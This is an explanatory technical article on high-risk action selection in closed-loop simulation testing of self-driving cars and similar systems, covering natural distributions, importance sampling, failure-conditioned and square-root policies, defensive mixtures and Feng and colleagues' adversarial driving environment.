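# High-risk action selection in closed-loop safety testing of autonomous systems

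## Closed-loop tests and the problem of rare failures

High-risk action selection is a technique for testing machines that act without a human at the controls, such as self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and simpler automatic controllers. During the test, a computer program controls everything around the machine, including other traffic, and at each moment favors the actions most likely to make the machine fail. Engineers do this because a well-built system fails so rarely in ordinary conditions that testing it under those conditions is very slow. Failures are therefore more common in the test than in ordinary conditions, and much of the theory deals with correcting for this difference.

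The *system under test* is the machine being evaluated for safety. The *tester* is the program that controls the machine's surroundings. A test is *closed-loop* if the system and its surroundings react to each other at every step.

### One run, step by step

In a simple example, a self-driving car is on a highway and a second car is 15 metres ahead of it in the next lane, travelling 5 metres per second slower. These positions and speeds make up the *state*. The tester reads the state and picks an *action* for the second car, which could hold its speed, accelerate, brake or change lanes. If the tester picks a lane change that puts the second car in front of the self-driving car, the self-driving car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The simulator moves both cars forward by one second and works out the new state, in which the gap is 12 metres and the cars are closing at 1 metre per second.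 The tester then uses this new state to pick the next action.

Suppose it next makes the front car brake, also at 4 metres per second squared. The self-driving car is still braking just as hard, so little happens, and a second later the gap is 11 metres. If the self-driving car had kept ignoring the cut-in, the same choice would have left a gap of 3 metres and a third of a second before impact. The danger of an action therefore depends on the state, which depends on what the system under test has just done. The loop repeats until the cars collide or the run reaches its set length.

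*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations much like this, with many cars, one-second steps and runs of 400 metres. Each surrounding car had 33 possible actions: a left lane change, a right lane change, and 31 accelerations between −4 and +2 metres per second squared. Eight surrounding cars therefore have more than a trillion possible joint actions at a single step, and a run has many steps.

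If the system under test drives from camera images, a closed-loop test has to update those images as the car moves. The simulator in *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates the camera images and laser-scanner returns that the car would receive in the current state, passes them to the driving software, and moves the car along the path the software plans. The other road users respond only after the car has moved.

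### Why a recording is not enough

A cheaper way to test is to play back a recording of real traffic. In the simplest form, called *open-loop* evaluation, the software receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, and the evaluator measures how far that path is from the human driver's. The proposed path does not affect the data the software receives next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with the first systematic analysis showing that these scores do not predict closed-loop performance. Their explanation is that small errors compound when the car acts on the software's output, that recorded traffic does not react, and that the car soon reaches situations unlike those in the data.

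An intermediate kind of test lets the tested car move freely while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, uses this method. Its advantages are that the trajectories are real, every run is reproducible, and the test doesn't rely on a model of how drivers react. But the other vehicles don't respond when the tested car departs from the recorded car's path.

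Li and colleagues ran four driving systems through the same scenes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that brakes when something blocks its way. Under replay, 39 to 47 per cent of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car drove into a car that had left its recorded path. When the traffic could react, collisions that were not the tested system's fault fell from 195 to 9 across 656 paired runs. Li and colleagues also conclude that replay under-counts the collisions that the tested car causes, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the rise from 113 to 139 with reactive traffic was not statistically significant. They have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Still, nearly all of the 195 collisions were artefacts of replay and could have led engineers to look for faults in the wrong place.

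Replay has a further drawback for the present purpose. It leaves a tester nothing to choose.

### The natural distribution

The *natural distribution*, written p(a|s), is the probability that the surroundings take action a in state s during ordinary operation. It is the baseline for judging whether a tester's choices are unusual. In the highway example, it would give the probability that a driver with that gap and speed difference cuts in, brakes gently, and so on.

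Feng, Yan and colleagues built theirs by counting. They took records from two projects at the University of Michigan in which instrumented cars logged their own motion and that of nearby vehicles, and sorted the records into six kinds of situation, such as following another car or changing lanes with one vehicle alongside. Then they worked out how often drivers took each of the 33 actions in each state. A natural run starts from a realistic arrangement of cars and draws every later action from these frequencies. The probability of the whole run is a product:

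p(run) = p(s₀) × p(a₀|s₀) × p(a₁|s₁) × … and so on to the last step.

The system under test adds no factor to this product. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, hold the system and its environment fixed, so only the sequence of the tester's actions, which they call *disturbances*, varies from run to run. A Stanford AI Lab overview of the field counts sensor noise and weather as disturbances, along with the behaviour of other road users or aircraft. Experts can supply the probabilities of disturbances where data are scarce.

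A "natural" driving distribution reflects the conditions in which its data were recorded. Feng, Yan and colleagues kept only records from highways, in daylight, on dry roads, at 20 to 40 metres per second, so their distribution does not cover a wet night in town. The choice of traffic model can also determine the result before the test begins. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) put the same simulated car through 5 million runs in each of two traffic models. The car had 276 accidents in traffic fitted to recorded driving, but none in the standard traffic simulator SUMO, because SUMO's designers built it to be free of accidents. Any failure rate from a simulator is therefore specific to the natural distribution used, and is only as reliable as that distribution.

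### Failure, and three things to want from a test

A *failure* is an event that the testers decide must not happen, defined precisely enough for a computer to check. For cars it is usually a crash, which *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines as contact with any object, moving or fixed, at any speed, that results in death, injury or property damage. For aircraft it is often a near miss. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

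Most of the methods treat the system under test as a *black box*: the tester can run it and observe its behaviour but does not use its internal workings. The internals are sometimes secret, but more often they are known and unhelpful, as with a neural network of many millions of parameters. Methods that analyse the internals can sometimes prove that no failure exists, though they are hard to apply to large systems. Black-box methods can test nearly any system that runs, but they cannot provide such a proof.

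Corso and colleagues distinguish three aims of black-box validation.

- *Falsification* looks for any run that ends in failure. One is enough, however odd.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the run with the highest p(run) among all those that end in failure.
- *Failure probability estimation* looks for the total probability of all failing runs together, which is the chance that a run drawn from the natural distribution will fail. Call it m.

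Falsification suits an engineer with a new build, since any genuine failure points to something to repair, and the most likely failure is a sensible place to start. Someone who has to decide whether the system may go into service needs to know m. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), covers both falsification and probability estimation.

Tests with different aims can rank the same systems differently. One car might crash only when three neighbouring cars make a bizarre joint manoeuvre, while another crashes in a fair share of hard but everyday cut-ins. Falsification would find a failure in both, and a search for the most violent crash may well rank the first car as worse. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) object in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* that worst-case testing exposes weaknesses but ignores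 how often the worst case occurs, so it reveals too little about real-world risk and may be an unfair way to compare designs. A falsification search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret. The Stanford AI Lab overview leaves open how sure one can then be that the system is safe.

### Representative and adversarial testing

*Representative testing* draws the surroundings' actions from the natural distribution. If real drivers cut in at a given gap once in a thousand chances, the simulated car does too. *Adversarial testing* draws them from another distribution, q(a|s), that favours dangerous actions, so the same car might cut in every second time.

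In Feng and colleagues' 2023 simulations, a car on a two-lane highway crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of natural runs, or about one in 6.3 million. When an adversarial tester controlled the traffic, the same car crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of runs, or about one in 310.

Representative testing needs no theory of what is dangerous, so it cannot miss a kind of failure just because nobody thought of it. Estimating m is also simple. Testers run the system n times, count the failures and divide by n. On average, this gives the right answer for the natural distribution in use. However, n has to be large when failures are rare.

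### How many natural runs it takes

The usual measure of precision in this field is the *relative half-width*, h: half the width of the confidence interval, divided by the estimate. An h of 0.3 means that the interval reaches 30 per cent to either side. Zhao and colleagues derive the number of natural runs from it in a few lines. Each run either fails, with probability m, or does not, so the fraction of failures in n runs has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)/n). Multiply by z, the number of standard deviations that the chosen confidence level calls for, and the result is the half-width. Divide by m to make it relative, and solve for n:

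n ≥ (z/h)² × (1−m)/m

When m is tiny, 1−m is practically 1, and the number of runs is about (z/h)²/m.

For 90 per cent confidence, z is 1.645. With h = 0.3, (z/h)² is about 30, so the test needs about 30/m runs. At the natural crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, that is about 190 million runs, the same number that Feng and colleagues report. At 400 metres a run, the test would cover about 76 million kilometres of simulated driving, and it would only establish that the crash rate is between roughly 1.1 and 2.1 in ten million.

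The 30 is the number of crashes the test must produce. Precision depends on how many failures occur, and the millions of uneventful runs are needed only to reach that number. Halving h to 0.15 raises the requirement to 120 crashes, which takes four times as many runs. Making each run longer reduces the number of runs but not the total distance. In the three-lane version of the same simulation, Feng and colleagues needed 100 million natural runs of 400 metres but only 1.7 million of 25 kilometres, and both come to about 40 million kilometres.

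The definition of failure matters far more. Zhao and colleagues studied cars that cut in front of a simulated automated car, and counted both crashes and *conflicts*, in which the automated car entered a zone close around the other vehicle. Estimating the conflict rate at 80 per cent confidence and h = 0.2 took 5,900 natural cut-ins. The natural driving distance they report for crashes works out at about 6 million cut-ins, a thousand times as many, with the same car and traffic. Counting near misses instead of crashes can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but a near-miss rate can stand in for a crash rate only if the two rise and fall together.

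Even near misses can be scarce. When Feng, Yan and colleagues simulated 2,000 kilometres of natural highway driving with each of two automated cars, they recorded no accidents, and no other car cut in within 1.5 seconds' driving of the car under test. A developer who had stopped there would have learned almost nothing about how either car handles a dangerous cut-in. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, make the same point about simulation in general, that plain sampling is inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. The problem gets worse as systems improve, since a car that crashes a tenth as often needs ten times as many runs, and a change to the software may mean starting the count again. On public roads, where a test can't be duplicated as it can in simulation, the distance required reaches hundreds of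 millions of miles.

An adversarial tester makes crashes more frequent. At one crash in 310 runs, thirty crashes take about 9,300 runs. These crashes do not directly give an estimate of m, because the adversarial crash rate is about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. Correcting for this requires importance weights, which multiply each crash by the natural probability of that run divided by its probability under the tester.

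We can judge any tester that favours risky actions by whether it finds faults faster than testing under ordinary conditions, and whether we can still use its results to estimate how often the system will fail in use.

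## What mathematics says about choosing an action

Any policy that favours risky actions has to put a number on the risk. Write v(s) for the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure if the surroundings behave naturally from here on. A run that has already failed has v = 1, and one that has finished safely has v = 0. Everywhere else, v is an average over the possible next actions:

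v(s) = sum over all actions a of p(a|s) × r(s,a)

Here r(s,a) is the *action risk*, the probability of failure if the tester takes action a in state s and behaviour is natural afterwards. Since v in one state depends only on the states that can follow it, a computer can calculate v by dynamic programming, which starts from the failures and works backwards.

In an invented example, a second car is just ahead in the next lane, and the tester can choose from three actions.

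| Action | Natural probability p | Action risk r | Criticality p × r | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5% |
| Brake hard | 0.099 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.3% |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.2% |

The third column of figures gives the *criticality* of each action, which Feng and colleagues base their driving tests on. The values add up to v = 6.08 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in about 16,400 natural runs. Cutting in is 50,000 times as risky as keeping lane, but drivers do it so rarely that its criticality is only about 56 times as large.

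### A policy that copies failing runs

Suppose someone watched natural traffic for long enough to collect a great many failed runs, and kept those that had passed through state s. In what fraction of them did the second car cut in? By Bayes' rule, it is the natural probability of cutting in, times the chance of failure after a cut-in, divided by the chance of failure overall. The same goes for every other action, so the surroundings in failing runs follow the policy

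q*(a|s) = p(a|s) × r(s,a) / v(s)

This is the *failure-conditioned policy*, and the last column of the table gives its values. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, derive it for a self-driving car among other vehicles. They also prove that a tester following it at every step produces only failing runs, in exactly their natural proportions. An action that makes failure impossible has r = 0, so the tester never takes it, and failure remains possible throughout the run.

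If every action in a state carries the same risk, r equals v, the two cancel, and q* equals p. The tester therefore behaves like ordinary traffic until it reaches a state where its choice of action affects the risk.

### Correcting the count

Correcting a failure count with importance weights is known as *importance sampling*, and Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces it back to calculations of nuclear shielding around 1950. Written out step by step, the weight of a run is

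w = p(a₀|s₀)/q(a₀|s₀) × p(a₁|s₁)/q(a₁|s₁) × … and so on to the last step

To estimate m, the natural failure probability, testers add up the weights of the failing runs and divide by the total number of runs. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the factors for the system's responses and for the physics are the same under both policies and cancel. The weight therefore contains only the factors for the tester's own choices, so testers can treat the system as a black box.

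The proof that this gives the right answer on average takes one line. The tester produces a given run with probability q(run), and the run, if it fails, contributes p(run)/q(run). So the average contribution is

sum over failing runs of q(run) × p(run)/q(run) = sum over failing runs of p(run) = m

The middle step is valid only if q(run) is above zero for every run that could fail naturally. Otherwise the sum on the left omits some failing runs, and the estimate is too low by exactly their probability. When the condition holds, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. A tester may skip runs that can't fail without biasing the estimate.

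The tester that always cuts in breaks this condition. It produces a failure every 20 runs, more often than any other policy in this example. But each failure has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate settles at 0.05 × 0.001 = 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, 18 per cent below the true 6.08 × 10⁻⁵. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The missing 18 per cent consists of crashes that follow hard braking or ordinary lane-keeping, which the test results would not reveal.

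A policy can also satisfy the condition and still miss failures in practice. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with two independent bell-curve variables, where a failure occurs when either exceeds 6, and both ways of failing are equally likely. Owen ran ten rounds of 1,000 samples using the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the sampling distribution to the failures found so far. The distribution moved towards one of the two failure regions, and the resulting estimate was about half the true failure probability. The final distribution gave the other region some probability, but so little that no samples landed there.

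### Zero variance, and what it takes

For the failure-conditioned policy, the weight has a remarkable form. Assume for now that the next state s′ follows with certainty from the current state and the tester's action, so that r(s,a) is the same thing as v(s′). Then p/q* at each step is v(s)/v(s′), and over a whole run the weight is

w = v(s₀)/v(s₁) × v(s₁)/v(s₂) × … × v(s at the last step)/1

Every v between the first and the last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these cancel. The last v is 1, which leaves w = v(s₀). For example, if the chance of a crash goes from 6.08 × 10⁻⁵ at the start to 0.05 after a cut-in, then to 0.4, then to 1, the three factors are 0.001216, 0.125 and 0.4, and their product is 6.08 × 10⁻⁵. A run that begins with hard braking has a first factor of 0.608, and its later factors multiply to 10⁻⁴, which gives the same product.

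Every run from s₀ therefore fails and has the same weight, which equals the quantity being estimated. The estimate has no variance, so a single run would be enough. If a test has many possible starting states, the tester must also draw the starting state in proportion to p(s₀) × v(s₀), and every run then has weight m.

There are two conditions, and no real test meets both. One is that r is known exactly, but anyone who knew r exactly could average it to get v without testing. Owen therefore calls this choice of q perfect but unattainable. *Importance Sampling via Variational Optimization* (2012), on the same problem in networks of linked probabilities, likewise says that finding the ideal distribution is no easier than the original calculation.

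In practice, the tester uses an estimate of r. This makes the result less precise but does not bias it, as long as the estimate is never zero for an action that can lead to failure, because the weights use the q that the tester actually followed. Only the relative sizes of the estimates matter, since multiplying every r by ten leaves q* unchanged. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) makes this point, which removes much of the circularity because a tester can know which actions are more dangerous, and roughly by how much, without knowing how often the system fails. However, if the estimate is much too low for some group of situations, the tester rarely visits them, and with a limited number of runs the result will often understate the risk.

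The other condition is that the tester controls all the randomness. If a sensor glitches at random, or the driving software itself makes random choices, then the same action in the same state sometimes leads to a crash and sometimes doesn't. The later v's then no longer cancel, which changes which policy is best.

### When chance decides the outcome

Go back to the three actions, but let the tester choose only once. After that, everything is left to chance: a cut-in ends in a crash 5 times in 100, and the tester can't influence which 5. The variance of one run's contribution to the estimate is now

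(sum over a of p² × r / q) − v²

In this example v² is negligible, about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the variance depends almost entirely on the sum. With natural sampling, q = p and the sum is v, or 6.08 × 10⁻⁵. Criticality sampling, which is the failure-conditioned policy applied to this one choice, uses q = p × r / v. Substituting this q cancels the r's and leaves v times the sum of the p's, which is v again. The variance is therefore the same as if the tester had behaved like ordinary traffic, even though the car now crashes in one run in 24.

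The reason is that a crash after a cut-in has a weight of 0.0012, while a crash after lane-keeping has a weight of 60.8. Thousands of cut-in crashes determine their part of the answer very precisely. But the tester keeps lane in only 1.5 per cent of runs, and only one in a million of those ends in a crash, which outweighs all the other crashes combined if it occurs.

A test of 10,000 runs under criticality sampling would produce about 411 cut-in crashes. In 85 per cent of such tests, no crash would follow hard braking, and the estimate would be close to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, with an apparent margin of error of 8 per cent that excludes the true value. In most of the other tests, one braking crash would add 6.08 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate and more than double it. For this kind of reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against judging precision from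 the variance of the observed results, which is small when the heavily weighted runs have not yet occurred.

Hesterberg's remedy is the *defensive mixture*. The tester follows the natural distribution with a fixed probability λ and its preferred policy q₀ otherwise, so that

q = λ × p + (1 − λ) × q₀

Since q is always at least λ × p, the weight p/q is at most 1/λ. A natural share of 10 per cent therefore caps the weights at 10. In the example, this share raises the proportion of lane-keeping from 1.5 to 10.3 per cent, cuts the largest weight from 60.8 to 8.7, and lowers the sum to 1.42 × 10⁻⁵. Hesterberg generally uses a natural share between 0.1 and 0.5, choosing a larger share when q₀ is a poor guess, and finds that the results are not very sensitive to the exact figure. In the example, a share of 0.5 lowers the sum further, to 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

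The best possible policy follows from minimising the sum directly. Uesato and colleagues prove that it is

q(a|s) proportional to p(a|s) × √r(s,a)

The proof concerns choosing a starting situation and leaving everything after it to chance, but the same mathematics applies to choosing a single action. In the example, p × √r is 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ for keeping lane, 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ for braking and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for cutting in. The tester therefore keeps lane 43 per cent of the time, brakes hard 47 per cent and cuts in about 11 per cent. This reduces the sum to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, less than a thirteenth of its value under natural or criticality sampling.

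The last column below gives the number of runs needed for a relative half-width of 0.3 at 90 per cent confidence, calculated from the variance as in the earlier formula for natural runs.

| Policy | Cuts in | One crash per | Sum of p²r/q | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.1% | 16,400 runs | 6.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 495,000 |
| Always cut in | 100% | 20 runs | biased | never enough |
| Criticality | 82.2% | 24 runs | 6.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 495,000 |
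| Criticality with 10% natural | 74.0% | 27 runs | 1.42 × 10⁻⁵ | 115,000 |
| p × √r | 10.6% | 187 runs | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 36,000 |

The most aggressive policy is not necessarily the most informative. Criticality sampling would produce about 20,000 crashes in its 495,000 runs, but by this measure they are no more informative than the 30 crashes of the natural test. The square-root policy produces about 190 crashes and needs a fourteenth as many runs.

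Variance makes criticality sampling look worse than it usually performs, though. If each test has 495,000 runs, a crash after lane-keeping would occur in about one test in 140 and would triple that test's estimate. The other 139 tests would usually come closer to the truth than natural sampling does. An engineer comparing two versions of the software might accept the occasional large error, but a regulator may not, because these errors come from the failures the method samples least.

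The square-root rule and the failure-conditioned policy are the two extremes of a general rule, in which the best q is proportional to p times the square root of the average squared contribution still to come after the action. If the tester controls everything that follows, each later run contributes exactly r, so the average square is r² and q is proportional to pr, which is the failure-conditioned policy. If the tester controls nothing that follows, a run contributes 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, so the average square is r and q is proportional to p√r, which is the square-root rule. A real test with some uncontrolled randomness falls in between.

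Uesato and colleagues have a more practical reason for making the exponent adjustable. Their theory gives one half, but they suggest that a larger exponent may work better if the risk estimates are too high, and a smaller one if they are too low. To sample from the policy, they draw a situation from the natural distribution, accept it with probability √r, or r to another chosen power, and repeat until they accept one. This takes little compute because they don't run the rejected situations in the simulator.

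### Why weights become unstable over long runs

A weight is a product with one factor for each step, so weights spread out quickly as runs get longer. The usual measure of this effect is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Let f(run) be the natural probability of a run given that it fails. The KL divergence of q from f is the average, over failing runs, of the logarithm of f(run)/q(run). It is zero if the tester produces only failing runs, in their natural proportions, and it grows as q departs from f.

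The relative variance of one run's contribution is the average of f/q over failing runs, minus 1. An average of positive numbers is never smaller than the exponential of the average of their logarithms, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

relative variance ≥ exp(KL) − 1

*Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives the general form of this inequality. Natural sampling provides a check. In that case, f/q is 1/m for every failing run, so the KL divergence is log(1/m) and the bound gives (1 − m)/m. This matches the factor in the formula for the number of natural runs.

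The KL divergence adds up over the steps of a run, so each step multiplies the bound on the variance. Suppose that nothing the second car does in the first 60 steps of a run affects whether a crash happens later. Drivers brake in 1 per cent of these steps, and the tester, hoping to cause a crash, brakes in 10 per cent. Each step adds 0.071 to the KL divergence. After 60 steps, the bound has grown by a factor of 72, and the average squared weight, which can be calculated exactly here, has grown by a factor of 176. If the run opens with 200 such steps, the factors are 1.6 million and 31 million, even though none of this braking could have caused a crash.

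Owen's slides give a numerical example of the same mistake. The problem is to estimate the chance that a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days, when about 18 is typical. Stretching all ten tasks fourfold made long projects common, but one sample out of 10,000 carried 43 per cent of the total weight, and the whole set was equivalent to about five equally weighted samples. When Owen stretched only the four tasks that determine the finishing date in the original plan, importance sampling cut the variance to about 1/1,200 of that of plain sampling.

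This also clarifies the common claim that importance sampling fails in high dimensions. Delecki and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the problem, but add that a well-designed policy can reduce it. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) notes that the KL divergence grows in proportion to the dimension when the components are independent, as they are in the braking example. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, object that claims about dimension are meaningless unless "dimension" is defined. For the statistical problems they study, the number of samples needed depends on an "intrinsic" dimension, which can be far smaller than the number of variables. The equivalent for a driving test is the number of steps at which the tester departs from the behaviour of failing runs, so a long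 run does not in itself increase the variance if the tester behaves naturally until its choices affect the outcome.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for a rare event, about exp(KL) runs are both necessary and sufficient, where KL is the KL divergence, provided that the logarithms of the weights do not vary too much between failing runs. With far fewer runs, the estimate is probably too low, so the system will usually look safer than it is. The bound on how many runs are sufficient is much looser. Owen calculates that a related theorem in the same paper guarantees 95 per cent confidence only with more than 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(KL) samples, so the result gives a sense of scale but is too loose for planning a test.

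Chatterjee and Diaconis argue from this that variance is a poor measure of accuracy when a few weights are very large, and that it often overstates how many runs are needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) also states that a few very large weights dominate the variance, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the effect of the large ones. It includes a case where the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite.

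The choice of measure changes the tester's policy. Several methods, including that of Delecki and colleagues, fit the policy by minimising the KL divergence, which makes the tester choose each action as often as it occurs in failing runs. In the example with a random outcome, this would lead back to criticality sampling, whereas minimising the variance leads to the square-root policy. The two measures differ in how much a rare, heavy crash counts, and neither is simply right.

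### What a defensive mixture can guarantee

In long runs, the cap on the weights also depends on how often the tester decides whether to act naturally. If the tester decides afresh at each step, with a 10 per cent chance of acting naturally, the cap is 10 per step and 10²⁰ over 20 steps, which is too high to be useful. If the tester decides once, at the start, and behaves naturally throughout one run in ten, the cap for the entire run is 10. The weight must then be p(run) divided by the probability of that run under the mixture of the two policies, whichever one produced it. Owen shows that dividing by the probability under only the policy that produced the run also gives an unbiased estimate, but with a higher variance.

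With a cap on the whole run, Owen's bound limits the variance to at most about 1/λ times that of natural sampling when failures are rare. A tester with a 10 per cent natural share therefore has at most about ten times the variance of ordinary testing, however poor its preferred policy. The natural share also increases the number of runs needed, because natural runs seldom fail. In the ideal case, where q* would give the answer in a single run, a 10 per cent natural share raises the number to about four for a relative half-width of 0.3. This increase is small if the risk estimates are any good.

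The insurance is also useful when one test is used to estimate several quantities. In a simple example from Hesterberg, a sampling distribution cuts the variance of the estimate of a 1-in-100 tail probability by a factor of 37, but increases the variance of the estimate of an ordinary average by a factor of 1,433. Similarly, a tester tuned to crashes may be nearly useless for estimating how often the car brakes uncomfortably hard.

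Bounded weights allow a guarantee from a finite number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a defensive mixture to choose starting conditions for a controller, and derives an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence. The usual limits for counting failures do not apply, because a weighted failure is not simply a 0 or a 1. The limit depends directly on the largest possible weight, so drawing a smaller share of runs from the natural distribution loosens it unless the variance also falls enough to compensate. In the paper's test on adaptive cruise control, the choice of share made almost no difference. The tester picks only the starting conditions, so the long products of weights do not arise.

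### Different aims, different policies

For falsification, where any failure will do, the best policy is to take the action with the highest r at every step. Uesato and colleagues prove the equivalent for starting situations, where the fastest way to find a failure is to run the single most dangerous situation repeatedly. Natural probabilities don't matter in either case. This policy produces the tester that always cuts in. It can cause the same crash many times, and engineers learn little from the repeats. It also depends heavily on the risk estimate being accurate where it is highest. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw a fresh batch of natural situations each time and run the one with the highest estimated risk.

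Adaptive stress testing aims to find the most likely failure, which requires yet another policy. This policy takes the action that begins the most probable failing run, regardless of how many other failing runs begin the same way. Suppose the 5 per cent risk after a cut-in is spread over 50 continuations, each with a probability of 0.001. Each complete run then has a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the risk after hard braking comes from a single continuation, that run has a probability of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. The most likely failure then begins with hard braking, although failures are five times as likely to begin with a cut-in. An engineer who repaired only the most likely failure would leave 84 per cent of the risk in place.

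Estimating m requires a policy that covers all the ways to fail, in proportions that depend on how much of the outcome the tester controls. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that this aim can also serve the other two, since a search that maps the failures will find some and can identify the most likely. That is true, but finding a crash this way can be slow. In the three-action example, the square-root policy takes 187 runs on average to produce a crash, while always cutting in takes 20. Someone with only an afternoon to test a new build would do better to always cut in.

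### The assumption behind every estimate

All of these results take p as given. If drivers actually cut in twice in a thousand chances rather than once, the true failure probability in the example is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 82 per cent higher. The zero-variance policy would still estimate it as 6.08 × 10⁻⁵ every time, with no sign of the error.

The values of p are sometimes little more than placeholders. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer write that the probabilities should come from driving data, but they had none for their simulations and chose simple values by hand. They gave a sudden major slowdown a probability of 0.001 in each 0.18-second step, an average of one every three minutes for each car. These values don't undermine their comparison of search methods, but a crash rate calculated from them would not be a valid estimate for a real road.

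Importance sampling does let testers find out how much the assumption matters without new runs. They only need to recalculate the weights of the existing runs with a different p in the numerator. Hesterberg counts this among the method's main attractions, and Owen calls it a what-if simulation. It works as long as the new p is not too far from the distribution the tester sampled from, since otherwise a few runs again receive most of the total weight. A developer can learn this way that doubling the rate of cut-ins would raise the crash rate by 82 per cent, but needs road data to learn how often drivers cut in.

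## Driving simulations checked against the natural crash rate

To use these policies in traffic, a tester needs an estimate of action risk for every nearby vehicle at every step. In 2021, Feng and colleagues built a highway test around such estimates and called it the *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*. They also ran the same simulated cars through natural traffic until enough crashes had occurred to measure the crash rate directly, so the adversarial test's estimate can be checked against that rate.

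### Choosing an attacker

At each step, the tester considers the vehicles closest to the car under test, up to eight within 120 metres, and follows the procedure below.

1. For each vehicle, look up the natural probability of each of the 33 manoeuvres in the current state.
2. Estimate the action risk of each manoeuvre and calculate its criticality.
3. Add up the 33 criticalities of each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the attacker, and the step counts as a *critical moment*. If every total is zero, there is no attacker.
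4. Draw the attacker's manoeuvre from a defensive mixture, and every other vehicle's manoeuvre from the natural distribution.
5. Multiply the weight of the run by p/q for the attacker's manoeuvre.

The mixture gives a share ε to the natural policy and the rest to the failure-conditioned policy, which is applied only to the attacker. In the earlier example with three actions, an attacker with ε = 0.5 would cut in 41 per cent of the time. Each cut-in would have a weight of 0.0024, and no action could have a weight above 2.

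A vehicle that behaves naturally has p = q, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the run's weight. The weight therefore has only one factor that can differ from 1 for each critical moment, however many vehicles are on the road.

### Estimating risk with a surrogate

The tester can't calculate action risk for a black box, so Feng and colleagues calculate it for a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in for the system under test that combines two standard traffic formulas. The intelligent driver model sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. MOBIL determines lane changes by comparing the acceleration available in each lane, with some allowance for the drivers behind. MOBIL normally gives the same choice every time in a given state, but Feng and colleagues turned this choice into a probability, ranging from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.9, because they did not know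 how the real system would choose.

For car following, the researchers estimated the risk of each action by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. The reward was 1 if the surrogate crashed and 0 otherwise, so the learned value of an action is its estimated probability of ending in a crash. Training took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

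For lane changes, the tester looks one step ahead. Suppose a vehicle in the lane to the left can stay or move right, and the car under test can keep its lane or move left or right. In two of the six combinations, one ends up following the other, because either the vehicle cuts in while the car keeps its lane or the car moves left behind the vehicle. The tester takes the car-following risk for these two outcomes and averages over all six, using the surrogate's probabilities for the car's choice.

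These estimates are rough because they treat the risk from each neighbour separately and extend only one step beyond a lane change. The natural share still keeps the result unbiased, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient test.

### Why adjusting one vehicle can be enough

Changing every vehicle's behaviour would make the weights spread out rapidly, because each altered manoeuvre adds to the KL divergence. Feng and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens if the tester changes only some of the variables, which they call the critical ones, and leaves the rest natural. The variance of one run's contribution is then

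variance = m² × χ² + D

The χ² term is the relative variance calculated for the critical variables alone, so the earlier lower bound, exp(KL) − 1, also depends only on them. D is the variance that remains because the natural variables also affect the outcome. If the critical variables fully determine the chance of a crash, D is zero.

Controlling a second attacker would reduce D if some crashes depend on two vehicles acting together, but it would add more factors to the weights. Feng and colleagues used one attacker at a time, partly because 91.5 per cent of US traffic deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles. Crashes with three vehicles can still occur in the test, because the attacker can change from step to step and the other vehicles still make dangerous moves at their natural rate, but these crashes are harder to measure.

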